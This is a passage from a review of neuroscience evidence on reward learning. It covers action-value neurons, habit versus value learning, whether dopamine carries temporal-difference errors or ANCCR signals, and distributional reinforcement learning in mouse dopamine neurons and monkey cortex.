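| Randomly mixed trials | 59% | 8.5% | about 7 |
| Randomly mixed trials, with sum and difference | 32% | 0.2% | about 160 |

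The last test passed 5% of policy neurons, so its likelihood ratio for value against policy is only about 6.

Shin and colleagues looked at sums and differences of action values in their rats and in three monkeys. Depending on the brain area, 26 to 63% of the rat neurons that responded to an action value also followed the sum. Neurons that encode only policy shouldn't follow the sum, so policy alone doesn't explain the results. The monkey results were similar, and drift could not have produced them because the values varied at random between trials. But the monkeys saw the size and delay of each reward on a screen, so their neurons may have encoded the value of the images rather than the actions.

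The second flaw is therefore only partly addressed. In the rats, 6 to 25% of the neurons that responded to an action value followed both the sum and the difference. By Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's standard, more than 5% of all the neurons in an area should pass both tests, because up to 5% of policy neurons would pass by chance. To meet that standard even at 25%, more than a fifth of all the neurons in the area would have to respond to action values. The rat analysis also used values estimated in blocks, not randomly mixed trials. Five of the eight areas represented sums and differences more strongly than the values of individual actions. Shin and colleagues conclude that most neurons carry a mixture of these signals. That is plausible, but it does not show that the brain computes a separate value for each action.

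### Learning from reward by habit and memory

The neural analysis starts from a model of behaviour, and that model can fit well for the wrong reason. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people. In the main task, people learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each picture, with two to six pictures at a time. The usual explanation combines working memory, which learns immediately but holds only a few items and soon forgets them, with a slower process that learns values from prediction errors. The slower process should matter more when there are more pictures than working memory can hold.

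Collins tested this by looking at which mistakes people made. If the middle key is right for a picture of a cat, and someone has wrongly pressed the left key three times and the right key once, a value learner will have learned more about the failure of the left key. Its next mistake should therefore more often be the right key. People avoided their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures, but with six pictures they showed no measurable tendency to do so in four of the five datasets that included six-picture sets. Late in learning, people in two datasets tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

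No combination of working memory and value learning that she tried reproduced this pattern. Even a value learner that ignored failures couldn't, because working memory still steered the model away from old mistakes. Something had to push the other way. The model that fitted best replaced the value learner with a habit process, which strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong. In simplified form,

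H ← H + α(1 − H)

where H is the strength of that link. (The fitted model also allowed a smaller change after an error.) This rule contains no reward, so on its own it performs at chance. But working memory finds the right key often enough for the habit process to strengthen it. In a simulated choice between two options, the habit process then developed preferences much like a value learner's. Experiments with two options would often miss the difference, since there is only one mistake to make.

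A similar idea appears in an earlier model known as "habits without value". Collins also found that a model combining habit and working memory fitted best in a version of the experiment with unreliable feedback, where averaging over many rewards should help, although only 34 people took part. She doesn't rule out value learning. A model that included it alongside habit and working memory fitted less well but could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and she allows that some other form of reinforcement learning might explain it.

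*Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (Bera, Fengler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a slow value learner. The study used a similar task but fitted a model to response times as well as choices. The estimated learning rate of the slow process was only about 0.007 in healthy people, but setting it to zero made the model fit both accuracy and speed worse. People later had to say which of two pictures had earned more reward, after delays too long for working memory to help. The values estimated from the learning phase predicted their accuracy to within about 2 percentage points on average. When fitted to choices alone, the model overestimated the learning rate and overpredicted accuracy on this later test by about 5 points.

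Setting the learning rate to zero removes slow learning, so it can't show whether the slow process learns values or habits. The later test is more informative because a habit depends on which key a person pressed, not on how much reward the picture brought. But people might learn what each picture is worth and still choose keys by habit. Bera and colleagues note that they could get the same predictions by tracking each picture's rewards and ignoring which key the person pressed. Both findings could therefore be right, since the brain may represent values that have little influence on choices in this task.

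That possibility complicates studies that use fitted values to interpret brain activity. In *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory*, Pedersen, Frogner and colleagues (2026) recorded scalp electrical activity from 510 people and found separate signals related to working memory and to the slow learner's values. They analysed only trials with correct responses and did not compare their model with a habit model. The value of the correct key and the habit of pressing it both grow with practice, so the signal related to value could reflect either. By contrast, *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* includes a habit process and does not claim that its reward learner corresponds to a particular neural mechanism.

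### How much of this applies to dopamine

In these examples, slow drift raised the rate of false matches to between two and four times the chance rate. The rate depends on how strongly a neuron drifts and how the task is arranged, so no single correction factor works for all the older studies. A study that reported value signals in 40% of neurons, when 10% would be expected by chance, might have found a real signal or none.

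Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein limited their criticism to action values and did not address the reward prediction errors attributed to dopamine neurons. Prediction errors are less exposed to drift because they include the reward just received. If that reward varies at random from trial to trial, a neuron whose firing drifts slowly will appear to follow it no more often than expected by chance. Subtracting each trial's baseline firing also removes much of the drift. In the classic experiments, where a cue announces a reward, the animal does not choose between actions, so a neuron has no such choice to encode.

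But a prediction error also depends on the expected reward, which changes slowly in tasks with blocks of trials. Evidence from such tasks that dopamine neurons subtract a learned value therefore needs the same corrections as evidence for action values. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* applies one of these corrections, using pseudosessions assembled from stretches of real behaviour.

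Collins's results make it harder to infer what dopamine is for from its effects on learning, though they come from people pressing keys and so don't show that dopamine neurons fail to signal prediction errors. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* tested people on placebo and on two drugs that act on dopamine. If dopamine can also improve working memory, as the study reports, then a drug that helps people learn from rewards need not do so by training values.

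## Whether dopamine carries a temporal difference error or something similar

Even if the dopamine signal is real, it can fit more than one theory. The neurons might carry the temporal difference (TD) error, a simpler prediction error, or some other quantity that looks like a prediction error in easy tasks.

### What the early tests ruled out

In one task that Schultz and colleagues described in 1997, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Over several days of training, the response of most dopamine neurons moved from the juice to the light, as the TD error does in the earlier worked example. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell far below its usual rate exactly when the juice was due. That was more than a second after the light came on, and no sight or sound marked the moment, so the dip must have depended on the monkey's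 own estimate of the time.

These results count against several simple accounts of what the neurons signal. If they signalled reward, they would have kept responding to the juice. If they signalled value, they would have returned to their usual rate after a missed reward, not fallen below it. If they signalled surprise of any kind, they would have fired more when the juice failed to come. The TD error fits these results but fits some other observations in the same paper less well. The neurons also fired in response to new objects the first few times they appeared, and to unrewarded things that looked like rewarded ones.

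Blocking, in which an animal learns little about a cue added to one that already predicts the reward, provides a causal test. If learning fails because there is no prediction error, and dopamine carries that error, then triggering a dopamine burst when the reward arrives should restore learning about the added cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier studies in which the burst did restore learning. This is good evidence that dopamine can drive learning, but it does not favor TD learning over Rescorla and Wagner's rule, which explains blocking equally well.

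Tests like these compare dopamine with one model at a time, and a modeller can often adjust a model that fails. The economist Andrew Caplin, the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues instead worked out what must be true of any signal that depends only on the gap between a prize and its prediction. For people playing lotteries, there are three conditions:

1. Whatever the lottery, a better prize must produce a higher signal.
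2. Whatever the prize, the signal must be lower if the lottery was more favourable.
3. All fully expected prizes must produce the same signal.

A signal that breaks any of these rules can't be a reward prediction error, whatever learning rate or measure of value the modeller chooses. In brain scans that the group published in 2010, activity in the human striatum followed the rules, but activity in the anterior insula, a region of the cortex, did not, which shows that the test can rule signals out. However, the scans measured blood oxygen, not dopamine, and a signal can pass the test without being a TD error.

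A more specific test is how the dopamine response moves from reward to cue. One-step TD learning passes an error back by one situation per trial. If the delay between cue and reward consists of many short moments, the burst should travel backwards through them over many trials. In a learner that linked cue and reward directly, the response to the cue would grow and the response to the reward would shrink, with no burst in between. For years, recordings showed no travelling burst. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported one in mice in 2022, and Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, treat the shift as an established observation.

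The gradual shift was a risky prediction for the one-step rule, though not for TD learning as a whole. In the TD(λ) family, a learner with λ near 1 corrects all its recent estimates at once, so its error signal shows almost no gradual shift. If Amo's group had found no shift, defenders could have kept TD learning by choosing a higher λ.

### Two explanations of one ramp

In 2003 Christopher Fiorillo and colleagues showed macaques five pictures, each followed two seconds later by juice with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The dopamine response to the picture rose steadily with the probability, as TD learning predicts. But average firing also ramped up during the two-second wait, most when the probability was 0.5. Because a reward is hardest to predict when its chances are even, Fiorillo's group concluded that dopamine neurons also signal uncertainty. TD learning seemed unable to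 explain the ramp, because the picture should come to predict anything that regularly follows it, leaving no error.

Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, argued that the ramp was a result of TD errors. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so in these recordings they rose about 270% above their usual rate for positive errors and fell only about 55% below it for negative ones. Suppose reward has probability p, the learner predicts p on average, and the recording shrinks negative errors to a fraction d of their true size. The average response when the reward is due is then

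p(1 − p) − d(1 − p)p = (1 − d)p(1 − p)

With d = 1/6, the value used in their simulations, this is about 0.21 when p is 0.5, about 0.16 when p is 0.25 or 0.75, and zero when the outcome is certain. The response is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, even though no neuron signals uncertainty.

The ramp before the reward comes from errors on earlier trials that are moving back toward the picture. Each trial ends in a positive or negative error, and a fraction of that error appears one moment earlier on the next trial. Any single trial therefore contains scattered small rises and dips. Because the dips are shrunken, they don't cancel the rises when many trials are averaged, and the average shows a smooth ramp that wasn't present on any single trial.

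Researchers could test the two explanations by recording many neurons at once and averaging across them within one trial. A smooth ramp would support the uncertainty explanation, while scatter would support TD learning. Niv and colleagues already had some evidence from a version of the task where the picture disappears well before the juice is due. Monkeys have to time the gap themselves, so their uncertainty should be at least as great, yet the ramp was smaller or absent. The response at the time of the juice was as large as before. A lower learning rate has this effect in the TD model, so the model can fit both tasks if monkeys learn more slowly across a gap.

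The unequal scaling of errors made the theory easier to refute because it was based on measured firing rates and led to a new prediction about single trials. The lower learning rate made the theory harder to refute unless someone measured that rate separately.

Dopamine can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward. The teleport experiment favoured the TD error over plain value as an explanation of these ramps, but *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* examines them using a rival theory that has no TD errors.

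### A theory that learns backwards from rewards

This rival is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), which Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022. A TD learner stores a prediction of what will follow a cue. An ANCCR learner stores how often the cue came before a reward. Each time a reward arrives, it checks whether the cue came first and updates p(cue | reward), the fraction of rewards that the cue preceded. It also keeps track of how often cues and rewards occur overall. Bayes' rule then turns the stored fraction into a forecast:

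p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

For example, a tone sounds 50 times an hour, and sugar water follows five of the tones and never comes without one. A tone preceded every reward, so p(cue | reward) is 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so the forecast is 0.1. If the experimenter stops giving sugar water, the forecast falls to zero because rewards have become rare. The stored p(cue | reward) stays at 1 because the learner updates it only when a reward comes.

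In this theory, a burst of dopamine makes an animal learn what caused the event that just happened. The burst controls how much the animal learns at that moment and does not measure how wrong a forecast was. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Namboodiri's laboratory, reports that this model also accounts for the known dopamine responses. If so, recordings like those of 1997 are about equally likely under both theories, and only newer experiments can decide between them.

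### How the time between rewards affects learning

In the TD rule, V ← V + αδ, the modeller chooses the learning rate α. If two groups of mice get the same cue and reward, they should learn about the same amount from each pairing, so the group with more pairings per hour should learn sooner.

Under ANCCR, the amount learned per reward should instead be proportional to the time between rewards. Its forecast combines a stored fraction with overall rates of events, which makes sense only if both cover the same stretch of the past. The learner updates the rates continuously but the fraction only at rewards. If its memory covers about an hour, each reward should count for about a sixtieth of the total when 60 came in that hour, and about a sixth when only six came.

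Burke and colleagues tested this by teaching thirsty mice that a quarter-second tone predicted sugar water. They counted a mouse as having learned once it reliably licked before the water came. The last column here is the product of the first two.

| Wait between trials | Pairings needed, on average | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
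| 5 minutes | 17 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With waits of 30 seconds to ten minutes between pairings, the number of pairings had almost no effect on how long the mice took to learn. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 pairings with one-minute waits and 3.6 with ten-minute waits. The rule failed with one-hour waits, for which it predicted that mice would need only 1.3 pairings.

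Mice with long waits also got fewer rewards per day and spent more time in the box with nothing happening, and either could have sped up their learning. But mice with one-minute waits and only six pairings a day still learned slowly, even when they stayed in the box for 55 minutes afterwards. Playing other tones during ten-minute waits did not slow learning to the rate seen with one-minute waits. Giving chocolate milk during the waits slowed learning only slightly, which suggests that the time between rewards of the same kind matters most.

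Another test separated the time between rewards from the time between tones. Giving water after only half the tones doubled the time between rewards without doubling the time between tones. The mice that learned under this schedule needed 45 rewards to do so, about half the usual number. When water followed a tenth of the tones, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, compared with four in mice that got water every ten minutes.

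Part of this finding was already known. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) lists it as well established that more rewarded trials per hour don't shorten training. In their theory, learning speed depends on how much information a cue gives an animal about when the next reward will come, measured as the ratio of the reward rate during the cue to the overall reward rate. Longer waits lower the overall rate, so the cue gives more information. But if water follows only half the tones, both rates halve and their ratio stays the same, so the number of rewards needed shouldn't change. Burke's partial-reward result therefore counts against both this theory and standard TD learning.

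Burke and colleagues tested whether a TD model could explain the data if its learning rate, α, were proportional to the time between rewards. They compared models by a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The TD model scored 445.5 with a fixed rate and 352.7 with the proportional rate, while ANCCR scored 347.2. The remaining gap favours ANCCR by about 16 to 1, far less than the original gap did. Even with the proportional rate, the TD model needed more training time when the waits were longer, and it got the final size of the dopamine response wrong. Burke and colleagues call the change ad hoc, because TD learning updates at every moment and nothing in it explains why the rate should depend on the spacing of rewards. They are right, and the change makes the theory harder to refute unless its defenders find a reason for it that also predicts something new.

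Defenders can also point out that the spacing result concerns α, whereas the main claim about dopamine is that it carries δ. A brain could compute TD errors and adjust how strongly it responds to them. But the same study also has a result about δ. In the worked example, the delay before a reward gained value sooner than the cue did. If the reward fails to come, the error is minus the value of the delay, so dopamine dips should appear at least as early as the response to the cue. In six mice that got water after half the tones, the cue response appeared after an average of 25 unrewarded trials and the dips only after 107. Small dips are hard to detect, but the cue response had nearly reached its full size before the dips reached half of theirs, so difficulty detecting them probably doesn't explain the whole lag.

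This is hard to reconcile with the travelling burst, which should leave value behind it as it moves back through the delay. Burke and colleagues allow that a TD model might fit if it learns the timing of the reward late. Measuring both the shift and the dips in the same animals would show whether the two findings conflict.

### Extra rewards with and without a warning

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) tested ANCCR against TD learning by giving mice extra water. The mice first learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time. On many other trials they got no odour and no water. The experimenters then added water to these empty trials. One group got it without warning, and another group smelled a new odour, C, before it came.

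In both groups, A still led to water 75% of the time and came before half of all the water, so a learner that relied on these two fractions would have treated the groups alike. Instead, the mice that got water without warning licked less after A, while those that got a warning licked as much as before. The dopamine response to A fell in both groups, but by less in the group with the warning.

TD learning can explain this because the response to a cue depends on how much value rises when the cue appears. Suppose there is no discounting, A is worth 0.75 and the wait between trials is worth nothing. Then the error when A appears is 0.75. If water sometimes arrives without warning, the wait might be worth 0.25, and the error would fall to 0.5. If C always announces the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing has less reason to expect water at that moment.

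But the simplest TD model failed because it represented only the time between a cue and its reward, and so predicted no change in either group. A version with a perfect clock running between trials predicted a fall in both groups, since the extra water came at the same times in both. Qian and colleagues could match the mouse data only with a particular account of how a mouse understands the time between trials. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) says that dopamine responses depend on what animals believe is happening and when, and concludes that the experiment reaffirms the TD theory.

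Namboodiri has criticised this freedom to choose inputs, and each new account of the mouse's beliefs makes TD learning harder to refute. Qian and colleagues reduced the problem by training a neural network with TD learning without specifying how it should divide up the task. The network developed a representation close to their best hand-built one. If modellers always had to use such a network, they would have less room to choose a representation that fits the data.

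ANCCR's supporters have also added an assumption. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) reply that mice may treat odours that come before the same reward as partly equivalent. If an odour comes before every reward, the general link between odours and water survives and protects what the mice learned about A. Water delivered without an odour weakens both this general link and the specific link between A and water. They note that Qian's mice learned about the second rewarded odour quickly, as would be expected if they were generalising from the first.

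The reply is plausible, because animals generalise between cues. It also makes ANCCR harder to refute, since the amount of generalisation is one more thing a modeller can adjust. An experimenter could test the reply by signalling the extra water with a cue that mice don't confuse with an odour, such as a flash of light. If the reply is right, the flash should protect A much less than C did.

Defenders of TD learning have also revised their account of licking. Qian's mice licked less after A even though A was just as likely to bring water, which conflicts with the common assumption that animals lick in proportion to value. Hennig and colleagues propose that the prediction error also drives licking directly. On the last day of initial training, mice licked more on trials with a larger dopamine response to A, with an average correlation of 0.33. Spontaneous peaks of dopamine between trials also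 preceded extra licking in most phases of the experiment. The proposed link is testable, but it would make licking a less reliable guide to what an animal has learned, which is a problem for any theory that relies on licking, including ANCCR.

### Whether rewards can erase a memory

If experimenters stop rewarding a cue, an animal stops responding to it but relearns the link quickly when the rewards return. Prediction-error theorists often explain the fast relearning by saying that the animal infers a new situation and keeps its old prediction for the old one. In ANCCR, the fast relearning comes from the stored fraction, which doesn't change while there are no rewards. ANCCR also implies that the animal would lose the memory if rewards kept coming without the cue.

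Jeong and colleagues tested this by teaching mice that tones A and B each led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard only A, without water. Another group heard A without water, but these trials were mixed with trials of B, which still brought water. Next, both groups heard both tones without water, and finally the original rewards returned. The first group began licking to A again within a few trials. The second group relearned A as slowly as it had first learned it, and 40% of its mice never relearned it.

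A prediction-error model could still explain this if the rewarded B trials made the second group think it was in the original situation, so that it unlearned A there. To rule this out, the experimenters played another group only A, without water, for five days. After these mice stopped responding, they had separate days on which B brought water. On the prediction-error account, those later days should not have affected the memory of A, but the mice relearned A more slowly than B. In another experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons when water followed B prevented the loss of A's memory, as ANCCR predicts.

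This is the best evidence for ANCCR so far, because the theory predicted an odd result that its rivals did not. But it comes from a preprint by the theory's developers, who also chose which rival models to simulate. The result would be much more convincing if it held up when a rival group repeated the experiment and fitted its own best model.

### Learning about events without giving them value

In 1997, Schultz and colleagues already saw a difficulty with a single error signal. If dopamine signals only that things are going better than expected, an animal could learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They suggested that other parts of the brain keep track of the details. Later experiments raised the possibility that dopamine also helps an animal learn these details.

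Sharpe and colleagues taught rats that one neutral cue, A, came before another, X. They then presented a third cue, C, together with A before X. Since A already predicted X, the rats would normally have learned little about C, but the experimenters used light to trigger a one-second burst of dopamine activity as X began. Later they paired X with food. If the burst had given C value, the rats should have pressed a lever to make C appear. They pressed no more for C than for a comparison cue, though they did press for X. But when C came on by itself, they went to the food port more than they did for the comparison cue. The burst had apparently taught them that C leads to X without making C valuable in itself.

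The failure to press the lever is weak evidence by itself, since only eight rats got the bursts and each got only eight. A second experiment was stronger because the value and association explanations predicted opposite results. When rats experience one cue followed by another too many times, they later respond less to the first cue. Dopamine bursts should therefore reduce responding if they speed up this learning and increase it if they add value, and they reduced it. These results count against the idea that dopamine always teaches value, but not against the idea that it signals an error.

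One response, proposed by Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Samuel Gershman in 2018, is that dopamine carries errors about sensory features as well as reward. These errors are calculated as in TD learning, but with a feature such as the taste of banana in place of the reward. If an animal expects a banana pellet and gets an equally good chocolate one, the reward error is zero, but the banana and chocolate errors are not. The review *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025) covers this wider kind of learning.

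This revision explains what the rats learned, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If any feature can produce an error, almost any dopamine response to something unexpected will fit. The theory still rules out lasting responses to events that an animal fully predicts. It would rule out more if its supporters said in advance which neurons respond to which features, and how strongly.

### What the disputes leave standing

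The activity of many dopamine neurons behaves like a prediction error. This claim seems safe for simple tasks, because ANCCR's supporters accept the classic recordings and dispute what the signal is for.

The original TD model, which has a fixed learning rate and doesn't represent the time between trials, can't explain Burke's or Qian's results. The broader family of TD models is still a serious candidate, partly because the teleport experiment and the travelling burst support its central idea, that the brain compares successive predictions. The brain may also have a circuit that makes this comparison. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes unpublished mouse data from Naoshige Uchida's team, in which dopamine neurons calculate the error using input from D1 cells in the striatum. But the family also remains a candidate because its supporters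 can change the models' learning rate, states and features.

ANCCR has made riskier predictions recently, and several have succeeded. But most of those tests come from the laboratory that developed it, and it needed an extra assumption to explain Qian's results, so it isn't clearly the better theory. Both theories could be partly right if the brain compares successive predictions but adjusts how much it learns based on the time between rewards.

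A full TD error would be the more informative match for judging convergence, but whether dopamine carries one is still disputed. If ANCCR is right, dopamine signals resemble TD errors only in simple tasks. The brain would be learning by working back from rewards to the cues that preceded them, whereas a TD algorithm predicts future rewards from cues.

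## Whether dopamine neurons encode a distribution of rewards

Ordinary TD learning predicts that dopamine neurons will all respond to a given reward as better than expected or all as worse, while distributional learning predicts that their responses will often be mixed. Researchers have found mixed responses in dopamine neurons, and related patterns in the prefrontal cortex and striatum. It is harder to determine whether anything other than distributional learning would produce the same recordings.

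### Seven reward sizes and 40 neurons

The main test by Dabney and colleagues used recordings from mice that received a drop of water of unpredictable size: 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres. On half of the rewarded trials, a smell signalled that water was coming but not how much, and on the other half the water came without warning. The Harvard laboratory trained six mice on this task, and the 40 dopamine neurons in the analysis came from five of them, with 16 from a single mouse.

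The team estimated each neuron's reversal point, the reward size that best separated increases in firing from decreases. Some neurons reversed between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. When the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Noise alone doesn't explain these differences, because reversal points estimated from random halves of each neuron's trials had a correlation of 0.58. Differences between mice don't fully explain them either, because in the mouse with 16 recorded neurons, 6 responded to the 5-microlitre reward with an increase and 5 with a decrease.

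The neurons also differed in how strongly they responded to positive errors compared with negative ones. The ratio τ, calculated from the slopes above and below the reversal point, averaged 0.48, close to the 0.5 of equal weighting, but it varied reliably from cell to cell. (One neuron never responded positively to any reward, so the team could calculate τ for only 39.)

The most specific prediction was that neurons with a higher τ would reverse at larger rewards. They did, and a relationship this strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. It also held within the mouse that supplied the most neurons. The team calculated τ from half of the trials and the reversal points from the other half, so that a chance error in one measurement would not affect both.

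Five other mice learned that three smells meant a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. An optimistic neuron should respond to the 50% smell almost as it does to the 90% smell, and a pessimistic neuron should respond to it more as it does to the 10% smell. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, whereas the team expected about three by chance. Neighbouring cells that probably supply the dopamine neurons with reward predictions showed a similar mixture.

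The team recorded most of these neurons in separate sessions, so a neuron might have looked optimistic only because the mouse expected more reward that day. But the mice's licking before the reward did not predict which neurons were optimistic. The team also recorded four neurons at the same time in one mouse, and these differed from each other too. Four is a small sample, but day-to-day changes in the mouse's expectations couldn't explain those differences.

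### Whether the analysis could have produced the link

The choice of time window partly explains why this analysis found differences that Uchida's laboratory had missed in the same recordings. According to the supplement to the 2020 paper, a single response curve, scaled up or down for each neuron, explained 80% of the variation in firing during the first 600 milliseconds after the reward. When Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds, the curve explained only 40%.

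They had a good reason to leave out those 200 milliseconds. The click of the water feeder triggered a burst of firing whatever the size of the reward, which hid any decrease in firing. But leaving out that period also made the neurons look more different from each other. This is less worrying because all three main findings held when the window was extended to 1,000 milliseconds.

The team's straight-line fits to the responses could also create a false link between slopes and reversal points. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and firing changes by the square root of the error's size, whether the error is positive or negative. A neuron that reverses at 8 can have positive errors of up to 2 and negative errors of up to 8. A line from the reversal point to the response at the largest positive error has a slope of √2/2, or 0.71, while the line to the response at the largest negative error has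 a slope of √8/8, or 0.35. The neuron therefore seems to have a τ of 0.67. By the same arithmetic, a neuron that reverses at 2 seems to have a τ of 0.33, although both neurons weight positive and negative errors equally.

Dabney and colleagues found this problem themselves and gave two reasons to think it didn't explain their result. The neurons' responses were close to straight on each side of the reversal point, with only 6 of 79 tests favouring a curve. The link also remained when they fitted a strongly curved function, with a correlation of 0.41. The second reason is more convincing because the team had measured rewards on a scale based on dopamine responses, which would tend to make the responses look straighter than they would if plotted against the volume of water.

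The team also simulated several simpler explanations. If each neuron had a fixed bias that affected only its response to reward, reversal points would vary, but τ would not rise with them. If that bias combined with a limit on how fast neurons can fire, noise could create apparent differences in reversal points, but τ would fall as the reversal point rose. Neurons with different slopes but one shared prediction could also appear to have different reversal points, but again τ would not rise with them. The team chose which alternatives to test, so other explanations may remain.

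### Reading the distribution from the neurons

If dopamine neurons reflect a set of expectiles, an analyst should be able to infer from them the rewards that the mice expected. Dabney and colleagues treated each neuron's τ as identifying an expectile, and its reversal point as that expectile's value. They then used a computer to search for a set of 100 rewards whose expectiles best fitted these pairs. In the earlier gamble example, neurons with τ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 had reversal points of 3, 4 and 5. Fifty 2s and fifty 6s would fit all three pairs, whereas a hundred 4s would fit only the middle pair.

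The reward distribution recovered from the mouse neurons had several peaks, as the real one did. The same method failed to recover these peaks from a simulation of ordinary TD learning. The match also became much worse when the team altered the τ values, so the method depended on the specific pairing of slopes and reversal points.

This result shows that the measurements fit together as the theory requires, but it doesn't test the theory independently. The method assumes that the neurons reflect expectiles, and it would produce some distribution from almost any set of pairs. It also limited the answer to the range of rewards in the task, although removing this limit gave similar but more variable results. The team couldn't measure τ in the three-smell task, so they estimated it from each neuron's response to the 50% smell, using the link they had found in the other task. The decoding for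 the three-smell task therefore assumed the relationship that most needed testing.

Successful decoding also shows only that the neurons carry the information, not that the mouse uses it. An analyst can combine cells from different mice and sessions, but a mouse can use only the activity of its own cells at the moment it makes a prediction.

### Prediction errors in the monkey cortex

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) looked for the same three patterns in macaques. Two monkeys chose between pairs of pictures that signalled different chances of reward. By the time of the recordings, they knew the pictures well enough to pick the better one 98% of the time.

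The team analysed only neurons that seemed to encode prediction errors. A neuron's firing had to change with the chance of reward when the monkey chose, and in the opposite direction when the outcome came. For example, a neuron that fires more for a picture that is likely to bring a reward should respond less to the reward itself, because the reward is less surprising. In the anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps guide decisions, 41 of 213 neurons met both criteria.

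These neurons varied in both reversal point and asymmetry. A neuron's asymmetry at the outcome predicted its reversal point at the choice, with a correlation of 0.41. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would arise about 8 times in 1,000. A neuron's reversal point also carried over to a second set of pictures with the same chances of reward, so it didn't depend on what the pictures looked like.

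The team found no evidence of consistent differences in reversal points in two other prefrontal areas, but few neurons qualified for the tests: 7 of 140 in the orbitofrontal cortex and 26 of 257 in the lateral prefrontal cortex. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 with 7 neurons and about 0.39 with 26. These tests could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the anterior cingulate cortex, so the team made no strong claim about either area.

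The reversal points are also less informative here than in the mice. A dopamine neuron's baseline firing is supposed to mean an error of zero, but many cortical neurons fire above baseline for every picture, good or bad. Muller and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's firing with its own average across trials. If a neuron fires more for better pictures, its firing must cross that average at some point, which depends on the shape of its response curve. The reversal points correlated at 0.87 with a direct measure of how much the curve bent.

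A simpler explanation of the correlation could be that all the neurons use the same prediction, but some respond disproportionately to large positive errors. The curves of those neurons would bend upward when the monkey chose, making their reversal points look high, and the neurons would respond more steeply to positive errors at the outcome. This explanation doesn't work for the mouse dopamine neurons, because all of them would still return to baseline at the same reward, where the error is zero.

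### When selecting neurons is legitimate

The way Muller and colleagues selected neurons could not by itself have created the correlation, although leaving out four-fifths of the neurons from an area can look like cherry-picking. They chose neurons by the direction in which their firing changed, and that rule does not require neurons with high reversal points to weight positive errors more. The correlation would have been guaranteed if they had kept only neurons whose reversal points and asymmetries were both high or both low.

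Selection is also reasonable because the theory is about neurons that signal prediction errors. Including neurons that respond only to the colour of a picture would add noise without testing the theory. But the result then applies only to the selected neurons. It does not show that the anterior cingulate cortex as a whole uses a distributional code, because most of its neurons were left out of the test.

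Choosing a brain area because it gave a positive result creates a different problem, since each extra area tested is another chance to find a match by accident. Muller and colleagues disclosed all three areas, so a reader can correct for this by multiplying the probability of a chance result by three. That raises it from about 0.008 to 0.024, which is still fairly low. The researchers then focused on the same area in a new set of recordings, which is a sound way to follow up a result found in only one area.

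### Learning at different speeds from good and bad surprises

The new recordings, from two other monkeys, tested a prediction that the mouse experiments could not. In a distributional learner, optimistic predictors should learn quickly from positive errors and slowly from negative ones. Suppose two predictors both expect a reward of 2, and the reward rises to 6 and stays there. A predictor with a learning rate of 0.75 for positive errors raises its prediction to 5, so its next error is 1. One with a rate of 0.25 raises its prediction to 3, so its next error is 3. Experimenters can look for this difference in how fast each neuron's response shrinks.

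The monkeys had to keep learning because the rewards attached to four pictures could change every five to nine trials. Of 240 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, 94 seemed to signal prediction errors. Muller and colleagues fitted four models to each neuron and tested them on trials left out of the fitting. One model allowed a neuron to scale its responses to positive and negative errors differently, another allowed it to learn from them at different speeds, a third allowed both, and the fourth allowed neither.

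| Differences allowed between positive and negative errors | Variation in firing explained |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Learning speed only | 12.1% |
| Response scaling only | 12.8% |
| Both | 13.3% |

The model that allowed both differences was significantly better than the rest, but the improvement was small, and no model explained much of the firing. In 33 neurons that met a stricter definition of prediction-error coding, the asymmetry in learning was consistent across separate parts of the data (correlation 0.62). It also correlated with the asymmetry in response scaling, but more weakly (0.37). The team found little evidence for the theory in the other areas it recorded, including two parts of the striatum, where again fewer neurons qualified.

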